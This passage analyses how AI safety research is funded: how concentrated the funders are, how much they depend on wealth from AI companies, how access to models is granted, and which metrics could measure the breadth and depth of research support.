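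*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, CSET and the AI Safety Fund as FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. Having several funders makes FAR.AI less dependent on any one of them, and several may have chosen it independently because its research is good. But each grant also makes FAR.AI look safer to the next funder, so earlier grants may have helped it win later ones. The announcement presents the funding as a vote of confidence in FAR.AI's research.

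Past success is useful evidence, and ignoring it would waste money, but some programmes give newcomers a chance to build a record. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, an average of about $7,200. It decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. The $9.15 million is less than a third of what FAR.AI secured in one year. Small grants can bring many people into the field, but they widen it for long only if larger funders later support the best of those people.

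Deeper model access is harder to build up gradually. The most revealing access at Anthropic and OpenAI has gone to a few embedded evaluators with established reputations, and a new group can't easily earn such a reputation without similar access. Security is a good reason to limit who gets this access, though newcomers could gain experience by joining an established evaluator's team.

### One large funder and AI wealth

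Coefficient Giving's dominance matters more because its future money may come largely from AI companies. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away so far. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization more than doubled the money it directed from other donors, to over $200 million, but that was only about a fifth of its giving.

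Smith reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets, much of it belonging to people at the two companies. If the owners gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually, and Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

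A nonprofit can still be vulnerable to a crash after it finds more donors. With five equal donors, it has an index of 0.20, which looks healthy. But if four of them hold all their wealth in AI shares, those shares fall by 60%, and donations fall in proportion, the nonprofit will lose 48% of its budget. Safety research could then shrink just when struggling companies have more reason to cut corners.

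Money from AI companies' employees could also make researchers hesitate to criticise those companies. Berger rejects the label "the Anthropic Foundation" for Coefficient and says it has less personal stake in the rivalry between the companies. In October 2026, Coefficient announced that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation will, by default, donate all shares from their investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This removes one financial interest but doesn't change where new donors' wealth comes from.

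None of this shows that donors have interfered with Redwood's work or anyone else's. The main risk is that researchers would have no other funder to turn to if a donor did interfere. The Astralis Foundation is a partial alternative, since it takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and expects to raise about $100 million in 2026. But that is a tenth of what Coefficient plans to spend on catastrophic risks, and Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited applications.

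### Measuring breadth and depth

Intermediaries could test both arguments much better by publishing a few figures each year.

| Measure | Calculation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| First-time recipients | Recipients with no earlier award from a major safety funder, divided by all recipients | A famous professor who is new to safety counts as a newcomer |
| Spread across institutions and countries | Sum of squared shares of money or GPU-hours, by institution and by country | Qualified applicants may be concentrated in the same places |
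| Independent deciders | 1 divided by the index, after merging funders that follow the same list | Outsiders may not know about the links |
| First-use rate | Awards that recipients have started to use, divided by all awards | One login counts as much as a year of experiments |
| Additionality | Winners' results minus those of similar applicants who lost | Small samples, and money that recipients move to other projects |

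Lavinda proposes the first-use rate and also wants programmes to report how long recipients wait before they can start and whether they keep using the resource. Depth of access needs separate figures, such as how many recipients could fine-tune a model, read its internals or study it before release. Averaging breadth and depth into one score would hide the difference between 10,000 people with chatbot access and six people with access through a company laptop.

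Evidence from science as a whole suggests that access to AI models can widen while researchers' control over them narrows. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models. Among papers that used or built on a model and whose authors all worked in poorer countries, the share relying on a model available only through an API rose from 0.4% to 10%. More researchers in those countries were using AI, but a growing share could not inspect or keep the model.

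The type of support may affect which models researchers use. Papers that acknowledged a company's credits were 3.8 percentage points less likely than comparable papers to use open-weight models, and no more likely to use or build on AI models overall. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to build on a model and to use open weights, by 1.1 points each. One possible reason is that credits tie researchers to one supplier.

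These are associations, and researchers who wanted a closed model may have been the ones who applied for credits. Only 940 papers mentioned credits, and the link to closed models lost statistical significance when the analysis included only papers with full country data. Still, a programme such as NAIRR that provides both credits and machine time should count the recipients of each separately, because the two groups may be able to do quite different research.
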